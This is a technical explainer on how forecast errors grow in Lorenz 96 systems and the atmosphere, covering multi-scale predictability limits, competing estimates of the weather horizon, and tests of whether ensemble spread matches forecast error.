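1. **Score every variable.** Compute the error over the whole ring, and also list the short-range error at each site. If a few sites have much larger errors than the rest, a score that omits them will mislead.
2. **Restart from the truth.** Run the same model from the exact true state. If the forecast fails at almost the same lead time, the model is at fault. If it lasts much longer, the initial error mattered. A steady rise from zero gives s directly.
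3. **Measure chaos alone.** Run a twin experiment with the forecasting model, using an initial error of realistic size at every site. Then compare forecasts started a day apart. If the two methods give different doubling times, the score is probably missing important variables.
4. **Compute the drift.** Restart the forecast from the true trajectory every six hours and add the short-range errors as vectors, keeping their signs. If the drift accounts for most of the original forecast's error, the model is the main cause. Repeat with 12-hour restarts to check that the result does not depend on the interval.
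5. **Search for a better start.** Look for a starting state within the observation error from which the forecast stays close to the truth until after the original failure. If one exists, a better estimate of the starting state could have prevented the failure. If a thorough search finds none, the model is at fault.

Orrell and colleagues derived a shortcut for the last step. The best start lies on the side of the truth opposite to the drift, so that the forecast begins a distance r to one side and ends r to the other. The forecast can therefore stay within r of the truth only while the drift is at most about 2r. In Lorenz and Emanuel's experiment, the drift is 0.4 per site after one time unit (five days), so a forecast with the weakened forcing should not stay within the observation error of 0.2 for much longer than that, wherever it starts. The rule is approximate and assumes that the drift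 is unrelated to the directions in which errors grow fastest.

For real weather, these steps have to use the analysis in place of the truth. Because forecasting centres produce the analysis with their own model, errors shared by the model and the analysis can go unnoticed. Orrell and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by treating a finer version of ECMWF's model as the truth. The best starting states they found for two coarser versions still led to errors of 114 and 82 energy units after two days, compared with a typical analysis uncertainty of about 45. Neither coarse model could stay within that uncertainty of the finer one for much longer than a day.

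## When small scales pass their errors up to large ones

The exponent λ₁ describes how errors grow only while they are extremely small. On the one-scale ring this hardly matters, because errors keep growing at that rate until they reach about a fifth of saturation. In a system with several scales, such as the atmosphere, λ₁ is set by the fastest process, which may have little to do with the weather a user cares about.

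### Why λ₁ can give the wrong horizon

Suppose the standard ring contains an extra process that is ten times faster and much smaller. Errors in this process grow at a rate of 16.5 per time unit and saturate when the total error reaches 0.1. From then on, only errors in the large variables can grow, at the usual rate of 1.65. An error that starts at 0.0001 takes ln(1,000)/16.5 = 0.42 time units, or 2.1 days, to reach 0.1. Under the quadratic law, it takes another 11.9 days to reach half of saturation, so the horizon is about 14 days.

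Neither growth rate gives this answer by itself. The horizon formula gives 3.3 days with λ₁ = 16.5 and 33 days with the large-scale rate of 1.65. Cutting the initial error tenfold adds 0.7 days, instead of the seven it would add at the large-scale rate, because it lengthens only the fast stage.

Errors in the atmosphere also grow faster at smaller scales. According to Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, errors in low-pressure systems double roughly every three days, those in the clouds inside them double faster, and those in the turbulence below cloud scale double faster still. Bednář and Kantz (2022), in *Prediction error growth in a more realistic atmospheric toy model*, say that the atmosphere's true λ₁ is so large that useful forecasts would be impossible if it set the predictability horizon.

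### A growth rate for each size of error

In 1996 Aurell and colleagues introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(E), which is the average growth rate of errors of size E. A twin experiment can measure it:

1. Run the model past its transient, and start a twin with an error far smaller than the smallest size of interest.
2. Choose a ladder of thresholds, each r times the one before, with r around 1.4 to 2. Keep the highest one well below saturation, or some runs will never reach it.
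3. Let the error grow through the lowest few thresholds without recording anything, so that it turns towards the directions in which errors grow.
4. For each later threshold E, record the time T that the error takes to grow from E to rE.
5. Repeat from many states on the attractor and compute λ(E) = ln r / (mean of T).

The calculation has to average the times T, because averaging the individual rates, (ln r)/T, would give too much weight to short bursts of fast growth. The program should also interpolate between time steps, because at a rate of 1.65 an error grows by a factor of 1.4 in about 0.2 time units, which is only four steps of the usual length.

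λ(E) should equal λ₁ at the lowest thresholds. On the one-scale ring, it stays near that value and then falls to zero as the error saturates. In a system with several scales, it falls in stages because each scale stops contributing to error growth once its errors have saturated.

Forecast archives seldom allow this procedure, because the observations determine how large the initial errors are. Bednář and Kantz therefore average the error at fixed lead times, calculate how fast the average grew over the last interval, and plot that rate against the average error. The rate is not quite λ(E), since forecasts with the same lead time have errors of many sizes, but it can also be calculated from real forecasts.

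### How a horizon can be strictly finite

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, asked what would happen if the growth rate kept rising as errors got smaller. They assumed that

λ(E) = aE^(−b), with a and b positive.

Here a and b are new constants, unrelated to those in the quadratic law and the two-scale model. The error then grows as dE/dt = Eλ(E) = aE^(1−b). Multiplying both sides by bE^(b−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of E^b, which is constant:

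d(E^b)/dt = ab, so E(t)^b = E₀^b + abt.

The time needed to reach a given error E is therefore

t = (E^b − E₀^b)/(ab), which is always less than E^b/(ab).

When small scales pass their errors up to large ones, even an infinitely small initial error reaches size E within a finite time. In the exponential stage of the one-scale model, an error takes a time (1/λ₁) ln(E/E₀) to grow from E₀ to E, where λ₁ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and this time has no upper bound as E₀ shrinks.

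Brisch and Kantz fitted their law to growth rates that Harlim and colleagues had measured in 2005 in the Global Forecast System, the main US weather model. With time in days and saturation set to 1, the fit gave a = 0.1 and b = 0.63. The table gives the time at which the error reaches half of saturation, calculated from these values, and compares it with the standard ring.

| Initial error (share of saturation) | Standard ring | Power law fitted to the weather model |
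|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 days | 6.5 days |
| 1% | 13.9 days | 9.4 days |
| 0.1% | 20.9 days | 10.1 days |
| 0 | no limit | 10.3 days |

With a 10% initial error, the two systems are almost equally predictable, so a forecaster who had never worked with smaller errors could not tell them apart. Reducing the error to 1% extends the forecast by seven days on the ring but by less than three under the power law, where even perfect data would then add less than another day.

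The horizon is finite only if the relative growth rate rises fast enough, as errors shrink, that the times spent at ever smaller sizes add up to a finite total. If errors grow at the rate −aE ln(E/E∞), the logarithmic law, the relative growth rate rises without limit as the error vanishes, but too slowly to meet this condition. The time for an error to grow from E₀ to E is (1/a) ln[ln(E∞/E₀)/ln(E∞/E)], which goes to infinity, extremely slowly, as E₀ shrinks to zero.

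The quadratic law with a source term also gives a finite horizon, because the error it describes grows even when it starts at zero. The source term originally represented model error. Bednář and Kantz report that Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reused it in 2019 to represent errors coming up from small scales in a perfect model.

### Tests on multi-scale Lorenz systems

To build a system that obeys the power law, Brisch and Kantz stacked five Lorenz 96 rings, each with seven sites and F = 15. Each ring varied ten times as much as the one below it and ran at half the speed. Neighbouring rings influenced each other through a weak coupling.

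Without coupling, errors in the fastest ring grow at a rate of 2.66 per time unit, so a tenfold increase takes about 0.87 units. That time doubles with each slower ring, reaching 13.9 units in the slowest, and the five times add up to about 26.8 units. An endless series of ever smaller and faster rings would add only 0.87 units more (0.43 + 0.22 + 0.11 + …). Physics Today uses the same kind of sum for the weather, with forecasts on ever finer grids gaining 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

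In the simulation, an error that started at 0.01 grew towards saturation near 220,000. Its growth rate halved with each tenfold increase in size, as the design implied, so b = (ln 2)/(ln 10) = 0.30. This confirms that coupled scales can produce power-law growth, but Brisch and Kantz chose the scales to produce it.

With only five rings, the horizon is not strictly finite. Once the error is smaller than anything the fastest ring can produce by itself, the error grows exponentially again, and each further tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the horizon by another 0.87 time units. Any computer model with a smallest scale also lacks a strictly finite horizon. In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, so Bednář and Kantz expect the growth rate to stop rising there too, but at a value so high that more precise measurements could never compensate for it.

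They also objected that the five rings are separate sets of variables, whereas the wind at a real place combines motions of every size. Their own system, an extension of the smoother models that Lorenz published in 2005, has one ring of 390 sites with a single value at each. A weighted average over neighbouring sites extracts the large-scale part. Averaging what remains over a shorter distance extracts the medium-scale part, and the rest is small-scale. Each part varies about ten times less than the next larger one.

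The power law fitted the first days of growth, and a version with saturation fitted the whole curve. Its fitted constants agreed with the growth rates and saturation levels of the separate scales. Bednář and Kantz could not rule out the quadratic law, which worked as a first guess, but they found no such explanation for its constants.

They then applied both laws to ECMWF forecasts of the 500 hPa height from 1986 to 2011, but could not tell from the data which law was better. The power law with saturation fitted very well and gave a predictability limit of 22 days. Brisch and Kantz had found 15 to 16 days in the US model, but they used the simple power law up to saturation. Growth slows as errors approach saturation, so their figure is probably too low even if the law is right. Both limits depend on extending a fitted curve to errors far smaller than any in the forecast records.

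### Which way error passes between levels

These horizons are usually explained by errors spreading from small scales to large ones. Peña (2026), in *Logit-Koopman coordinates for scale-resolved forecast-error growth*, measured how errors pass between levels in a three-level Lorenz 96 system. The system has 36 slow variables, 360 intermediate ones and 2,880 fast ones, with F = 18. Truth and forecasts used the same equations, so there was no model error. A data-assimilation scheme supplied the starting states for 200 forecasts of six time units each. Peña ran another 200 forecasts with the coupling between levels switched off, which left only the slow ring active.

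The coupled forecasts began with a squared error of about 5% of saturation in the slow variables, 56% in the intermediate ones and 48% in the fast ones, so the small scales were already about half unpredictable at the start. Errors in the slow variables grew about a third as fast with coupling as without it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling, because the two sets of forecasts also differed in climatology, observation errors and starting accuracy.

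Peña defined error energy as half the sum of squared errors at a level and calculated how much passed between levels. In the coupled forecasts, it mostly flowed from larger scales to smaller ones. The net flow was from the slow variables to the intermediate ones in 91% of samples during the first 0.1 time units, and in nearly all of them after 0.3 units. This flow removed slow-level error energy at a steady relative rate of about 1.2 per time unit, 60% of the rate of the model's own damping. Peña suggests that an error in a slow variable pushes all the small variables attached to it in the same direction, whereas their random initial errors partly cancel out.

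To test whether small-scale errors still affect the slow variables, Peña started forecasts with perfect slow variables but kept the errors in the other two levels. Errors appeared in the slow level immediately. For the first 0.1 units, error energy flowed from small scales to large ones in every sample, but after 0.3 units it did so in only 8%. The average slow-level error then followed nearly the same curve as in the ordinary forecasts, about 0.7 units later, which is 3.5 days by the usual convention. The delay was 0.70, 0.69 and 0.76 units at thresholds of 25%, 50% and 70% of saturation.

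Small scales can therefore limit a large-scale forecast without supplying most of the error energy, because an error they start in the slow variables then grows through the slow ring's own instability. On a one-scale ring, perfect knowledge of every variable would remove the limit, but in Peña's system, perfect knowledge of the slow variables gained only 0.7 units. Starting with perfect small variables and the usual slow-level errors helped even less, and the average slow-level error stayed within 5% of its usual curve. Observing the slow variables better therefore helps most at first, but the gain is limited while the small scales remain poorly known. The 200 forecasts overlapped and followed a single true trajectory, so the exact delay may not apply to other systems.

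None of this was visible in the shape of the error curves. In the coupled forecasts, the squared slow-level error grew almost linearly for much of the time. Errors spreading upwards through many scales would produce this, but the measured energy flowed mostly downwards. Peña also compared several growth laws by transforming the error so that each law would give a straight line. The logarithmic law gave the straightest line for five of the eight average curves and the quadratic law for two, but both came close on all eight. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the growth.

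### A test in a wind tunnel

Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, looked in a real flow for error growth that depends on the size of the error. Nobody can restart a wind tunnel from almost the same state, so they used analogues, which are moments in a long record that resemble each other. Lorenz had tried analogues with weather maps in 1969. He expected close matches to separate faster, relative to their initial difference, than poor ones, but he had too little data to test this systematically.

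The record came from a probe that measured air speed 25,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds in strongly turbulent flow. For most of the analysis, Granero Belinchon and colleagues defined the state at each moment as three successive measurements. For every state in an 84-second stretch, they found the 50 closest matches in a separate 419-second stretch, then measured how quickly the matches drifted apart from one another.

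The squared error grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time, and finally levelled off at twice the variance, as it does on the Lorenz ring. Close matches separated fastest, as Lorenz had expected. The error depended on how close the match had been only at short delays. Turbulence theory predicts that the squared velocity error grows in proportion to time in the middle stage. This is the power law of Brisch and Kantz with b = 2, since E² = E₀² + 2at. The theory therefore implies a finite horizon for turbulence, at least until viscosity becomes important.

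The measured growth rates also depended on the initial error, even in the exponential stage, where they should not. Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute this to sampling. Rare, violent events have different growth rates, and because they have few close matches, they appear mostly among the pairs with large initial errors.

Wind-tunnel data avoid the objection that the scales were designed to give the expected answer, but they provide a weaker test than a twin experiment. Three successive measurements at one point cover less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Two moments can match in those three numbers while the surrounding air is quite different, so some of the fast early separation may come from differences that were there from the start. Using 10 or 15 measurements per state made the exponential stage slightly longer, as one would expect if the shorter states left out relevant information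 about the flow.

### The two-week limit for real weather

The two-week limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 work on scales, which many people credit for it. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a 1966 statement that put the limit of deterministic forecasts at about two weeks, based on the best global models of the time. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the estimate to an error-doubling time of five days in the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early simulation of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. The original limit therefore depended on the size of the starting error, and better observations would have extended it.

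In 1969 Lorenz asked how long uncertainty below the scale of clouds would take to spoil a forecast of a cyclone, even with perfect observations of the cyclone itself. The answer sets a limit on forecasts that better observations cannot extend. Brisch and Kantz list several estimates of such a limit from flow equations, including 7 days by Thompson in 1957, 10 by Robinson in 1967 and about 14 by Lorenz.

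The 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues used forecasting models from ECMWF and the United States, and Brisch and Kantz give the predictability limit it found as 15 days. According to Penn State's *Predictability limit*, an account of the same research, forecasts of daily weather in the mid-latitudes are now reliable for nine to ten days, and new technology could add four or five more over the coming decades. Forecasts have gained about one day per decade, so at that pace the extra four or five days would take 40 or 50 years.

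Whether the atmosphere has a strict limit on predictability depends on how its energy is distributed across scales. An eddy of size ℓ and speed u turns over in a time of about ℓ/u, and errors of that size should grow at a similar pace. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ranges in aircraft measurements of wind. Above roughly 500 to 1,000 km, energy is inversely proportional to the cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe). Speed is then proportional to size, so eddies of every size turn over in the same time. If this continued down to the smallest scales, each halving of the smallest observed size would extend the forecast by the same amount of time, without limit.

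At smaller sizes, energy falls only as the 5/3 power of the wavenumber. The speed of an eddy of size ℓ is then proportional to ℓ^(1/3) and its turnover time to ℓ^(2/3), so each halving of the size shortens the turnover time by about 37%. The turnover times over all successive halvings add up to less than three times that of the largest eddy in this range, so the predictability horizon is finite.

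The multi-level Lorenz systems show that this mechanism works in simple equations. They cannot show how many days of predictability it allows in the atmosphere, because whoever builds the system chooses how each level's speed relates to its size.

### The claims of 2026

In September 2026, Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reported that Wei Zhang of the University of Miami and Zoltan Toth of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had estimated a theoretical limit of 129 days, give or take seven. Their paper in *Advances in Atmospheric Sciences* makes no assumption about how small errors grow. Toth objects to earlier estimates because nobody can observe or model errors that small, so any assumption about them is somewhat arbitrary. His objection also applies to the fitted power laws.

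Zhang and Toth reason that a sealed atmosphere would be predictable forever if its initial state were known perfectly. But the real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose photons arrive with random phases, and this randomness destroys information at the smallest scales first and eventually at all scales. They argue that no information about the initial state can survive once sunlight has replaced all of the atmosphere's energy, and that this replacement time is the limit of predictability.

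Zhang and Toth estimate that a forecast with a perfect model and a perfect start would keep some trace of skill for up to 129 days. They add two periods of 57 days to the 14 days of skilful forecasts available today. Only one of these periods extends the skilful range. During the other, skill would be just below the level that today's forecasts show. By that count, skilful forecasts could reach about 71 days, although Toth told Physics World that they could reach 129.

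The Lorenz 96 model shows that replacing a system's energy is not enough to remove the information about its initial state. On average, forcing supplies energy at the rate 2E, where E is the total energy, so the ring replaces its energy every half time unit, or 2.5 days. Yet with an initial error of 0.01, forecasts on the standard ring last 18.9 days, or more than seven replacements, before the error reaches half of saturation. They can last longer still with better data, because the forcing is constant and known. The argument for the 129-day upper limit depends on randomness in sunlight spreading up to the scale of weather systems. Small-scale errors could spread that far in much less time, so the upper limit is compatible with a true limit of two or three weeks.

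*New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, October 2026) presents an AI model as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. The article features Judah Cohen, a climatologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and concerns forecasts for two to six weeks ahead, which usually target a different quantity from daily weather. MIT's *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* describes a 2025 contest, run by ECMWF, that scored predictions of temperature patterns over several weeks. A team working with Cohen won the autumn round with a model that combined machine learning with measures of Arctic conditions.

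Such patterns can stay predictable after the daily weather no longer is. Garg and colleagues explain that sea-surface temperature, soil moisture, snow cover and some stratospheric winds change far more slowly than storms and influence the average weather for weeks or months. A forecast that next month will probably be colder than usual does not contradict a two-week limit on forecasting which day a storm will arrive.

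A result with GraphCast, Google's AI weather model, is more relevant to daily weather. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, reports that University of Washington researchers obtained accurate forecasts more than 30 days ahead by adjusting the model's initial conditions, though only on historical data. Like the search for a better starting state described earlier, the result can show that good initial conditions exist, but not that a forecaster could have found them in time.

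A model may also make the weather look more predictable than it is. According to PreventionWeb's *AI meets its match*, Selz and Craig found that AI weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits real forecasts. If small errors grow too slowly in a model, its twin experiments will show a long horizon even if the atmosphere's real horizon is short. Measuring λ(E) would reveal this fault, because the growth rate would not rise as the error shrinks.

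## Building an ensemble and testing whether its spread matches its error

Forecasters usually estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. They run the model many times from slightly different starting states and measure how far the runs drift apart. If small errors grow too slowly in the model, the runs stay too close together and the estimated uncertainty is too low. Averaging past errors takes less computation, but it gives the same uncertainty every day, even though some starting states are easier to forecast from than others.

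### Starting the members

On the standard ring, with a correct model, the experiment takes six steps:

1. Run the model past its transient and save a state every 0.4 time units (two days). These states and the run that follows each one are the truth.
2. Add a Gaussian random error of size σ_a to every site of a saved state. The result is the forecaster's analysis.
3. Make n members by adding new Gaussian errors of the same size to the analysis.
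4. Run every member forward.
5. At each lead time, compute the members' mean and their variance about it at each site. The square root of the average variance is the spread.
6. Compute the root-mean-square difference between the ensemble mean and the truth.

Leutbecher's ECMWF course uses this design, with values of σ_a from 0.01 to 1.0.

An easy mistake in step 3 is to centre the members on the truth, which a real forecaster does not know, instead of on the analysis. With σ_a = 0.2 and 20 members, the ensemble mean would then start only 0.2/√20 ≈ 0.04 from the truth while the spread would be 0.2, so the ensemble would seem to have far too much spread.

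The direction of the starting errors matters as well as their size. Random perturbations shrink before they grow, whereas errors left over from earlier forecasts do not, so the spread can fall behind the error even if the two start out equal. *Ensemble Forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007) reviews three remedies. Breeding repeats the rescaling step of the twin experiment, but rescales the gap to the size of a typical analysis error. ECMWF's ensemble of 50 perturbed forecasts used singular vectors, the starting errors that grow most over a chosen period, such as two days. Other centres ran several analyses in parallel, each with slightly altered observations, and started a member from each. In one comparison using a simplified atmosphere and no model error, methods that sampled the actual distribution of starting errors gave more consistent ensembles than breeding or singular vectors.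 The advantage was largest early in the forecast and had almost disappeared by day five.

Leutbecher (2007), in *Ensemble forecasting and flow-dependent estimates of initial uncertainty*, found a similar time limit on the 40-site ring. The simulated forecaster observed every site every six hours, with errors of about 0.5. A Kalman filter blended these observations with the latest forecast to produce analyses with an average error of about 0.15, and calculated the likely error of each analysis. Leutbecher then ran 100 members from each of 180 analyses, comparing perturbations based on the filter's error estimate for that day, its long-run average, an equal error at every site, and the estimate for a different day chosen at random. Using the right day's estimate improved forecasts for up to about five days. Only gross errors in the starting uncertainty, such as a spread much too large everywhere,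 seemed able to harm the ensemble at all lead times.

### Random terms for missing processes

If the forecaster has the right equations, the ensemble members need to differ only in their starting states. If the model leaves out small-scale processes, the members also need to differ in how they represent the effects of those processes. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, argues that no parameterization can determine these effects exactly, because the atmosphere has no clear gap between the scales a model computes and those it omits. The same large-scale state can occur with many small-scale states, each affecting it differently.

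A stochastic parameterization therefore adds a random term to the formula for the average effect. In the two-scale Lorenz 96 model, the formula is often a cubic polynomial in the large variable X_k, fitted to a run of the full system. The random term e then changes from one time step to the next as

e_t = ρe_{t−1} + σ_e√(1 − ρ²) z_t,

where z_t is a new standard normal random number, σ_e is the typical size of the term and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it carries over. With ρ = 0, the random terms in successive steps are independent and largely cancel. With ρ close to 1, a member that receives a push in one direction keeps receiving it for a while, and drifts away from the others. If ρ = 0.98, the variance of the accumulated pushes over many steps is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 99 times larger than with independent terms of the same size, so the displacement is about ten times larger.

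Meteorologists call this kind of noise red noise, and many weather models use it. Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues (2017) reported in *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* that random terms made ECMWF's ensemble more reliable and reduced its error.

### Why spread should equal error

In an ideal ensemble, the truth is statistically just another member. Suppose that for a particular forecast, the truth and the n members are all independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The truth differs from μ by s² in mean square, and the average of the members differs from μ by s²/n. The two differences are independent, so the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is

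s² + s²/n = s²(n + 1)/n.

The members' variance about their own mean, computed with a divisor of n − 1, averages s². Over many forecasts, the root-mean-square error should therefore equal the spread times √((n + 1)/n), a factor of 1.05 for ten members and 1.01 for 50. Dividing by n instead underestimates the variance and changes the factor to √((n + 1)/(n − 1)), or 1.11 for ten members. Using the wrong factor can make a small ensemble look underdispersive when it is not.

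The same reasoning shows why an ensemble mean seems to forecast better than a single member. A member and the truth are two independent draws, so their mean squared difference is 2s², and the member's error is √2 times the spread. At saturation on the standard ring, a single forecast has an error of 5.1, while the mean of a large ensemble has an error of 3.6, the same as always predicting the climatological mean. A horizon measured with an ensemble mean is therefore not comparable with one from single forecasts. If the threshold is 95% of the single-forecast saturation error, or 4.85, the average error of a good ensemble mean never reaches it, so the ensemble mean has no horizon.

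Matching average spread to average error is a weak requirement. Leutbecher and Palmer point out that an ensemble of random states from the model's climatology meets it perfectly, although it contains no information about today's weather. An ensemble with the same spread every day could also meet it if that spread were right on average. In a reliable ensemble, the total variance of the members over many forecasts must also match that of the observations, a property that *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) calls climatological reliability. Checking for it reveals a forecasting model whose variables vary too little, but a random ensemble from the right climatology passes this test too.

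### The binned test

Spread is useful if errors are larger when it is larger. The binned test measures this, at one lead time, by comparing forecasts with similar spread:

1. For every forecast and every site, record the variance of the members and the squared error of their mean.
2. Sort the records by variance and divide them into groups of equal size.
3. In each group, average the variances and the squared errors separately, and take the square root of each average.
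4. Plot the error of each group against its spread.

For a reliable ensemble with many members, the points lie on the diagonal. If all the errors are larger than the spread, the ensemble is underdispersive. If the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, the spread is too small on quiet days and too large on uncertain ones. A horizontal line means the spread gives no information about the size of the error.

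The averaging in step 3 should use variances, not standard deviations. If two forecasts have spreads of 1 and 3, the average spread is 2, but the root-mean-square spread is 2.24. Comparing the error with the average spread would make a reliable ensemble look overconfident by 12%. The difference is small when the spreads in a group are similar.

Leutbecher ran 180 forecasts of 40 sites and divided the resulting 7,200 records into 20 groups of 360. If the errors in a group are independent and Gaussian, the group's root-mean-square error is uncertain by about 4% with 360 records and 7% with 100. Errors at different sites in the same forecast are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

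Leutbecher and Palmer applied the test to 89 ECMWF forecasts of the 500 hPa height in early 2006, using 2,160 grid points and 20 groups. Five days ahead, the error in the 5% of cases with the most spread was about 4.5 times the error in the 5% with the least. Some of this contrast arose because the weather is always harder to forecast in some places than in others. After they divided by the average spread at each place, the ratio fell to 2.7, which measures how well the ensemble distinguished one day from another. The Lorenz 96 ring does not need this correction, because all its sites have the same climatology.

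Two days ahead, the ECMWF ensemble's points formed a line that was too flat, with errors smaller than the spread when the spread was large and larger when it was small. Even a perfect ensemble can produce this pattern if it is small, because its spread is only an estimate from a few members. The group with the smallest spread includes many cases in which the members happened to fall close together. With 20 members, chance alone changes the measured spread by about 16% from case to case. If the true spread varies by about 30%, a case with twice the measured spread has an error only about 1.7 times as large on average. With 100 members, the error is about 1.9 times as large. A careful test should use many members or compare the result with a simulated perfect ensemble of the same size.

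### Why spread says little about one forecast

Even a perfect ensemble cannot predict the exact error of a single forecast. Its spread gives the typical size of the error, and the actual error is one draw from a distribution of that width. If one forecast has twice the spread of another and both errors are Gaussian, the one with the larger spread will still have the smaller error about 30% of the time.

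For this reason, the correlation between spread and absolute error is low in practice. *Global and Local Skill Forecasts* (Houtekamer, 1993) uses a two-parameter random model to describe how much the expected error varies from day to day in a simplified three-level atmosphere. According to Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, the logarithm of the spread in this random model is normally distributed, and its standard deviation β measures how much the spread varies between forecasts.

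To derive the correlation, write the error at one site as e = sz, where s is the spread and z is a standard normal number independent of s. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or 0.80, and the average of z² is 1. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over many forecasts,

covariance of s and |e| = √(2/π)(⟨s²⟩ − ⟨s⟩²),

variance of |e| = ⟨s²⟩ − (2/π)⟨s⟩².

The variance of s is ⟨s²⟩ − ⟨s⟩². Dividing the square of the covariance by the product of the two variances gives

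corr² = (2/π)(⟨s²⟩ − ⟨s⟩²)/(⟨s²⟩ − (2/π)⟨s⟩²).

For a log-normal spread, ⟨s⟩²/⟨s²⟩ = e^{−β²}, and the formula becomes

corr² = (2/π)(1 − e^{−β²})/(1 − (2/π)e^{−β²}).

At β = 0.5, e^{−0.25} = 0.779, so corr² = 0.141/0.504 = 0.279 and the correlation is 0.53. As β grows, the correlation rises toward an upper limit of √(2/π) = 0.80. The table gives the correlation for other values of β, along with the ratio of a fairly large spread (one standard deviation above the mean on the logarithmic scale) to a fairly small one (one standard deviation below).

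| β | Large spread divided by small spread | Correlation in a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.72 |

Grimit and Mass say that β is usually between 0.3 and 0.5 in real forecast ensembles, so a correlation of 0.4 may be close to the best possible. The same reliable forecaster will also have a higher correlation in a system whose predictability varies more. On the Lorenz ring, β must fall towards zero near saturation, because every ensemble then has about the same spread. A near-zero correlation at long lead times therefore doesn't indicate a fault.

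Grimit and Mass check the formula by simulation. They draw a spread from the log-normal distribution, draw the members and the truth from a Gaussian of that width, and repeat this 10,000 times. With 50 members and β = 0.5, the perfect ensemble predicted the error's distribution only 6% better, on a standard score, than using the same distribution of past errors every time. The improvement was largest when the spread was unusually large or small. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, likewise concluded that spread is most useful at its extremes. The perfect ensemble improved the score by 16% on the simpler question of whether the truth would fall in the same tenth of the climatology as the forecast.

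The correlation also depends on how the study measures spread and error. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, show that its ceiling is 1/√3, or 0.58, when a study correlates the variance with the squared error. They suggest finding the attainable value by treating a randomly chosen member as the truth. For ECMWF forecasts of rain over the Brahmaputra river basin, one to ten days ahead, they found correlations of 0.33 to 0.41, where 0.49 to 0.68 was attainable. Although the raw correlations were low at every lead time, the ensemble did better relative to the attainable value as the lead time grew.

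They also compared the ensemble with a statistical formula that predicted the error from the amount of rain in the forecast. At short lead times, the formula did slightly better than the ensemble's spread. A similar test on the Lorenz ring could use a formula based on the energy of the starting state, which is higher in the less stable regions of the small ring that Maiocchi and colleagues mapped. If such a formula predicts errors as well as the spread does, the ensemble is not worth the computation as an estimate of uncertainty.

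The limit of 0.80 applies to the error at a single site. The root-mean-square error over the whole ring combines many random draws, so chance affects it less, and a correlation above 0.80 is not necessarily a mistake. With ten independent errors of equal size, 2/π in the formula would become 0.95, and the correlation at β = 0.5 would rise from 0.53 to 0.90. The gain should be smaller in practice, because averaging over the ring also reduces the variation in spread, and therefore β.

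### Which random terms work best

Several studies have used the two-scale Lorenz 96 model to test whether machine learning can improve on a polynomial with red noise. In *Using Probabilistic Machine Learning to Better Model Temporal Patterns in Parameterizations*, Parthipan, Christensen and colleagues (2022) compared that polynomial with two neural networks. The first was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce random samples that a second network cannot tell from real data. The second was their own recurrent network, which learns from data how the random terms should depend on the past. They ran 40 ensemble members from each of 745 starting states.

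The polynomial and the recurrent network had the smallest errors. The recurrent network's spread matched its error better after 0.75 time units, or about four days. The GAN had the largest error and was underdispersive, even though it also used red noise. But Parthipan and colleagues trained the recurrent network on runs with four different forcings and the other two models on only one, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

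*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) is the most detailed study of the sources of spread. The true system had two scales, with eight large variables, 32 small ones attached to each, and F = 20. The forecasting model computed only the large variables. Kühbacher and colleagues took 300 starting states, 20 time units apart, from one long run of the true system. They made 20 perturbed copies of each state, with errors of 0.25, or 5% of the climatological standard deviation of 5.07. They ran each copy 20 times with different random terms, which gave 400 forecasts from each starting state.

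The first experiment used perturbed copies of the full system, with no model error. The distance between members grew exponentially for about two time units and levelled off after three to four (15 to 20 days). After that, the spread was about equal to the climatological standard deviation. The perturbations affected only how quickly the members became unrelated, not how much the system varied in the long run.

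The forecasting models used one of several kinds of parameterization:

- **Cubic polynomial.** This has no random term, so members differ only in their starting states.
- **Polynomial with red noise.** This adds the random term with memory.
- **Bayesian polynomial.** Each run uses slightly different coefficients, drawn from the range that the data allow.
- **Normalizing flows.** These neural networks turn random numbers into a realistic range of small-scale effects for a given large-scale state. One version also used the previous large-scale states, and another learned the memory of its random numbers during training.

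The 400 forecasts from one starting state can be arranged in a grid to divide their spread by source. Each row shares a starting perturbation, and each column shares a set of random terms. The variance of the row averages measures the effect of the perturbations, and the variance of the column averages measures the effect of the random terms. The rest of the total variance comes from the interaction between the two, because the effect of a set of random terms depends on the starting perturbation.

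The plain polynomial had no random terms to add spread. Those in the Bayesian polynomial added almost none until about three time units, because the large training set fixed the coefficients almost exactly. Plenty of data removes uncertainty about the best formula, but not the variation that no formula of the large variables can capture. Most of the flows without memory gained their early spread mainly from the starting perturbations. Spread grew fastest in the two models with memory, the polynomial with red noise and the flow that learned memory during training, and random terms supplied most of their early spread.

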